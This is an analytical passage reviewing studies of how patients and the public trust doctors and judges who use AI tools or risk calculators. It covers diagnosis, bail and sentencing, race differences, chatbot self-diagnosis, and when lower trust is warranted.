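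Patients also complain about human doctors who don't listen. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) reports American adults' concerns about decisions by doctors, simple risk calculators and AI. About 11% of comments on doctors concerned patients' preferences or their say in the decision, compared with 9% for calculators and 6% for AI. One person wrote that the doctor "does not take my considerations seriously". The researchers assigned each comment to a single category, so the figures may miss people who worried about neglect but mainly distrusted AI. Still, the figures make it doubtful that people assume a doctor without a machine will give them individual attention.

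### A simple calculator and an AI system

If people treated a machine as just one more source, the kind of machine a doctor consulted shouldn't much affect their trust in the doctor. Rossi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. In June and July 2024, they gave 1,185 American adults six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or a vaccine. Each recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or a doctor with a risk calculator, which works out the chance of something like a stroke from a few facts, such as age and smoking. Each participant saw every source twice.

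Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. Compared with the doctor with a calculator, the odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 1.35 times as high for the doctor alone and 0.59 times as high for the doctor with AI. If 80% of participants who expressed either trust or distrust trusted the doctor with the calculator, these ratios would imply about 84% for the doctor alone and 70% for the doctor with AI.

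People therefore don't treat all intermediaries alike. This refutes a descriptive version of the intermediary view, which says that patients who learn a machine was consulted react as they would to any other aid. The view itself is about what patients have reason to trust, so their reactions don't refute it.

However, participants had read before the survey that a calculator's prediction is easy to explain because it uses simple maths, whereas AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". Some may therefore have rated AI lower for being opaque rather than for being a machine. The score that court staff add up for a bail hearing counts as a calculator under the survey's definition, so a defendant might mind it less than a program that nobody can explain.

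Participants rated whether they trusted "the doctor and AI" to make a recommendation, so someone with complete confidence in the doctor and none in the software could reasonably disagree. The lower rating may therefore reflect doubts about the tool, the doctor or both, and it doesn't show how much trust people lost in the doctor.

When asked which of the three they would prefer, between 46% and 54% of participants chose the doctor with a calculator in five of the six decisions, although they had said they trusted a doctor alone more. The exception was whether to see a psychiatrist about depression, where 42% chose the doctor alone, 40% the doctor with a calculator and 18% the doctor with AI, so most people still wanted the doctor to use one of the two tools. The doctor with AI was the least popular choice in all six decisions, with about a fifth of the votes.

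People can consistently trust a doctor working alone and still want her to use a calculator. People's intentions to follow the doctor's advice varied less than their trust. They were slightly less likely to say they would follow a doctor who used AI than one who used a calculator, but using a calculator made no significant difference compared with a doctor working alone.

### Accuracy and the presence of a clinician

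*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that told people how accurate the AI was, which none of the experiments above did. Between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025, the researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each participant made six choices, each between two possible visits. The visits differed at random in the AI's accuracy, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the system and what data its developers had used. The researchers averaged over all the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

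| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist (same comparison) | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner (same comparison) | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population (compared with no information) | 11.9 |
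| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered more than a clinician's presence. Ratings of trust followed nearly the same pattern as choices. These results support Mainz's claim that people mostly care whether a program works, but the size of the accuracy effect depends on the starting point. Much of the effect comes from avoiding an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would want to buy. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence does. If the effects add up, the average person would slightly prefer an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician present to one better than a specialist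 without a clinician.

All the visits used AI, so the study doesn't show whether people would rather have avoided it. The study also didn't specify the clinician's role, so some participants may have pictured a doctor checking the diagnosis, and others someone to answer questions. A person might value the clinician's company and explanations without expecting the clinician to catch mistakes.

Participants were no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men than one they knew nothing about. They may have assumed the worst about the unknown AI, or they may not have known that a program can be less accurate for people missing from its data. The second possibility is worrying here because programs that diagnose rashes have sometimes been less accurate on some skin tones.

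### Patients who ask a machine themselves

A patient can also consult AI before or after seeing the doctor and compare its answers with the doctor's. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, studied people in China who did this, interviewing 48 between August 2025 and January 2026 and then surveying 546 others in late January 2026.

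Patients who said that AI had helped them understand a diagnosis, or had agreed with their doctors, tended to trust doctors more. One interviewee with stomach pain feared he had a virus that was in the news. The AI and his doctor both identified his diet as the more likely cause, and their agreement made him more willing to accept the doctor's diagnosis.

Disagreement could have the opposite effect. Another interviewee had a radiating pain that AI suggested might be shingles. Her doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. She came to trust the first doctor less, though she still relied on a doctor to settle the question. The first doctor wasn't necessarily wrong, since ruling out breast disease may have been sensible.

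The survey can't show that agreement causes trust. People who already trust doctors may remember more agreement, and the researchers didn't adjust for differences such as age or health. The AI consultation and the doctor's appointment also didn't have to be about the same illness. All 546 people had chosen to use AI for their health, so they probably thought better of it than people who avoid it.

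A chatbot's agreement with a doctor also means little if the doctor asked the same chatbot, and the patient and doctor might not tell each other that they used it. Many of the patients interviewed hid their use of AI because they feared it would look like distrust, but those who mentioned it generally said their doctors reacted well.

### Judges who use AI

Experiments on courts have often compared a human judge with a machine that decides alone. *Algorithms in the court* describes early research on algorithms in general, in which people found them less fair than humans for some tasks but not others. Results for courts are more consistent. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* summarises an earlier experiment by Chen and others in which people rated a human judge's procedure as fairer than a robot judge's in arbitration, bail and sentencing.

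For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 American adults online, about a third of them black, a third Hispanic and a third white. Half read about a judge's bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, used an AI tool as well as expertise but still made the decision, or relied fully on the tool.

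On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, the judge who used expertise alone averaged 3.44, the one who combined it with AI 3.35, and the one who relied fully on AI 3.21. Ratings of legitimacy followed the same order, at 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14. Consulting the tool lowered the judge's ratings by only about a fifth of a standard deviation on either scale, a little less than the drop in trustworthiness for the advertised doctors.

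These scales may understate the reaction to the judge in the story, because most of their questions were about judges in general. Participants also picked words from a list to describe what they had read. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point to the score, and each negative word, such as "biased", subtracted one. The average scores were 7.20 for expertise, 5.59 for expertise combined with AI, and 1.41 for AI alone. Relative to the spread of the answers, consulting the tool lowered this score about twice as much as it lowered the scale ratings, and relying on the tool entirely lowered it far more.

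Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested the same three arrangements in two larger experiments with 7,651 participants in all. People found a machine's recommendation fairer when a human judge reviewed it and kept the final authority, which closed at least part of the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine. In Fine's experiment, keeping the judge involved closed between 56% and 72% of the gap, depending on the measure. People evidently care whether a human judge decides, but participants in these experiments were told that she did. The results don't show how people would react to a judge who formally decides but almost always agrees with the machine.

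### Differences by race

People who expect unfair treatment from judges might welcome a machine. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of black Americans said that courts and police treat black people less fairly than white people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of an AI judge's decisions more than members of the majority group did. The sample as a whole generally preferred human judges.

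Fine's team concludes that black participants found AI-assisted decisions fairer than white and Hispanic participants did, but the average ratings of procedural fairness show a more complicated pattern.

| What the judge relied on | Black participants | Hispanic participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail: expertise | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail: expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
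| Bail: AI | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing: expertise | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing: expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Sentencing: AI | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Black participants rated the judge who relied fully on AI clearly higher than the other two groups did for sentencing, but lowest of the three groups for bail. The groups' ratings hardly differed when the judge combined AI with expertise, the only one of the three arrangements that is clearly decision support. Black participants also rated judges' legitimacy slightly higher overall, including when no AI was involved, and the effect of AI on legitimacy didn't differ significantly by race.

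There is some evidence that black Americans are more open to a machine that replaces a judge's discretion in sentencing, but no evidence that they are more open to a judge who consults one. Worry about judges' prejudice could explain this, since a judge who can overrule the machine can still act on that prejudice. But the pattern for bail and the Hispanic participants' low ratings of AI in sentencing don't fit this explanation.

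Participants who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among black participants than white ones. The link may exist because judges' approval reassures people, or equally because people who like AI assume that judges do too.

### Imagined visits and real patients

Nobody in these experiments had an illness or a court case that depended on the answer. Participants in the German studies were about 25 on average, yet they imagined being treated for glaucoma, which mainly affects older people. The American samples were more varied, but they also consisted of people who answer surveys online. A frightened patient may think less about software than a survey participant does, or may worry about it much more.

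Surveys of real patients help only a little, because most ask about AI in general rather than a decision the patient has just received. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 hospital patients said they would trust AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. That measures their trust in software and doesn't show how much they trust their doctors. Koshmanova and colleagues surveyed 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer, of whom 86% trusted health institutions. When asked whether they were willing to have AI used in their own diagnosis, 45% said yes, 45% were unsure and 10% said no. Among the unsure and unwilling, the most common serious concern was losing human contact. In interviews, patients found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by doctors, so trust could fall sharply after a well-publicised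 mistake.

Smaller studies suggest the same. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes interviews with ten Danish patients who were willing to share their health data for AI as long as it supported, not replaced, their family doctor. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis*, a systematic review, found that patients' acceptance of AI was commonly associated with human oversight and doctors remaining accountable. But patients who ask for human oversight may imagine a doctor who checks everything, and the experiments on doctors' deference show that many doctors do not.

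Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In the first German experiment, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust but had no significant effect on willingness to follow the doctor's advice. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every imagined visit ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act, which people may follow to be safe. In another experiment they mention, people trusted AI readings of mammograms less than doctors' readings but would still have had a biopsy that AI recommended. The woman in our example was instead advised to wait six months. If she doubts that the finding is "probably benign", waiting is not the cautious choice, so distrust may affect her behaviour more.

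The comparisons in these experiments don't quite match the choice that hospitals and courts face, which is whether to tell people about a program already in use. Reis's advertisements come closest, because one version didn't mention AI. The other experiments on doctors and judges mostly compared using a machine with not using it, so their results mix the effect of learning about the machine with the effect of the machine itself. People also don't always take in what they are told. In the first German experiment, 15% of respondents gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards how the doctor had used AI. Patients would probably miss a notice in a hospital's paperwork more often.

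The experiments on doctors took place between June 2024 and October 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Bracic and colleagues' results suggest that people would trust better programs more, provided they knew the programs were better. But people also learn how programs fail as they use them, and a patient whose chatbot has confidently given her wrong answers may be less happy to hear that her doctor uses one.

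There is even less evidence about courts. Fine's and Chen's participants read about other people's cases, and someone awaiting his own bail decision might care more about going home than about how the judge decided. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of British civil, family and administrative justice, identified 45 tools in use or development. It found public evaluations for only a small minority of them and concluded that evaluations had not yet measured key outcomes. A court could supply some of the missing evidence by asking defendants, after randomly chosen hearings with and without a score, whether the judge had listened to them.

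### When lower trust is an improvement

Researchers who find that AI lowers trust often suggest ways to restore it. Reis and colleagues, for example, advise doctors to explain why they use AI and how it benefits patients. This is good advice if the doctor's work deserves the trust. On O'Neill's account, a fall in trust is a loss only if the decision-maker was as trustworthy as people believed.

Some of the public's doubts are well founded. The German participants trusted a doctor less when she saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images, because they feared that a wrong suggestion would sway her. In experiments, deliberately wrong suggestions did sway many doctors. A patient who becomes more cautious for this reason judges more accurately how far she can rely on her doctor.

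People have less reason to be reassured by other arrangements. They trusted a doctor more when a program only highlighted features, but that kind of program misled Taib's breast-screening readers. They also trusted a doctor who formed a view before seeing the advice, but Goddard's general practitioners worked that way too, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds.

Other distrust is mistaken. A patient who avoids a good doctor because her office uses AI to schedule appointments gives up good care and gains no protection. A woman who stopped going for mammograms because AI helps read them would probably be worse off, since the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without. The harm from lower trust therefore depends partly on what patients do about it. Ding and Wang's interviewees mostly responded to disagreement by asking questions or seeing another doctor, which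 can expose a mistake with little harm to the patient.

A defendant has fewer options, but his distrust may prompt his lawyer to challenge the score. He then gets a better hearing if the judge listens. If she doesn't, he has good reason to keep distrusting her and a reason to appeal.

Efforts to raise trust can also succeed without making anyone more trustworthy. A hospital could tell its doctors to announce a diagnosis before opening the program, and patients would probably like it. But at that point, patients would rate a doctor who changes her diagnosis whenever the program disagrees as highly as one who changes it only for good reason. To tell them apart, patients would need to know how often each doctor had changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, which hospitals don't normally track.
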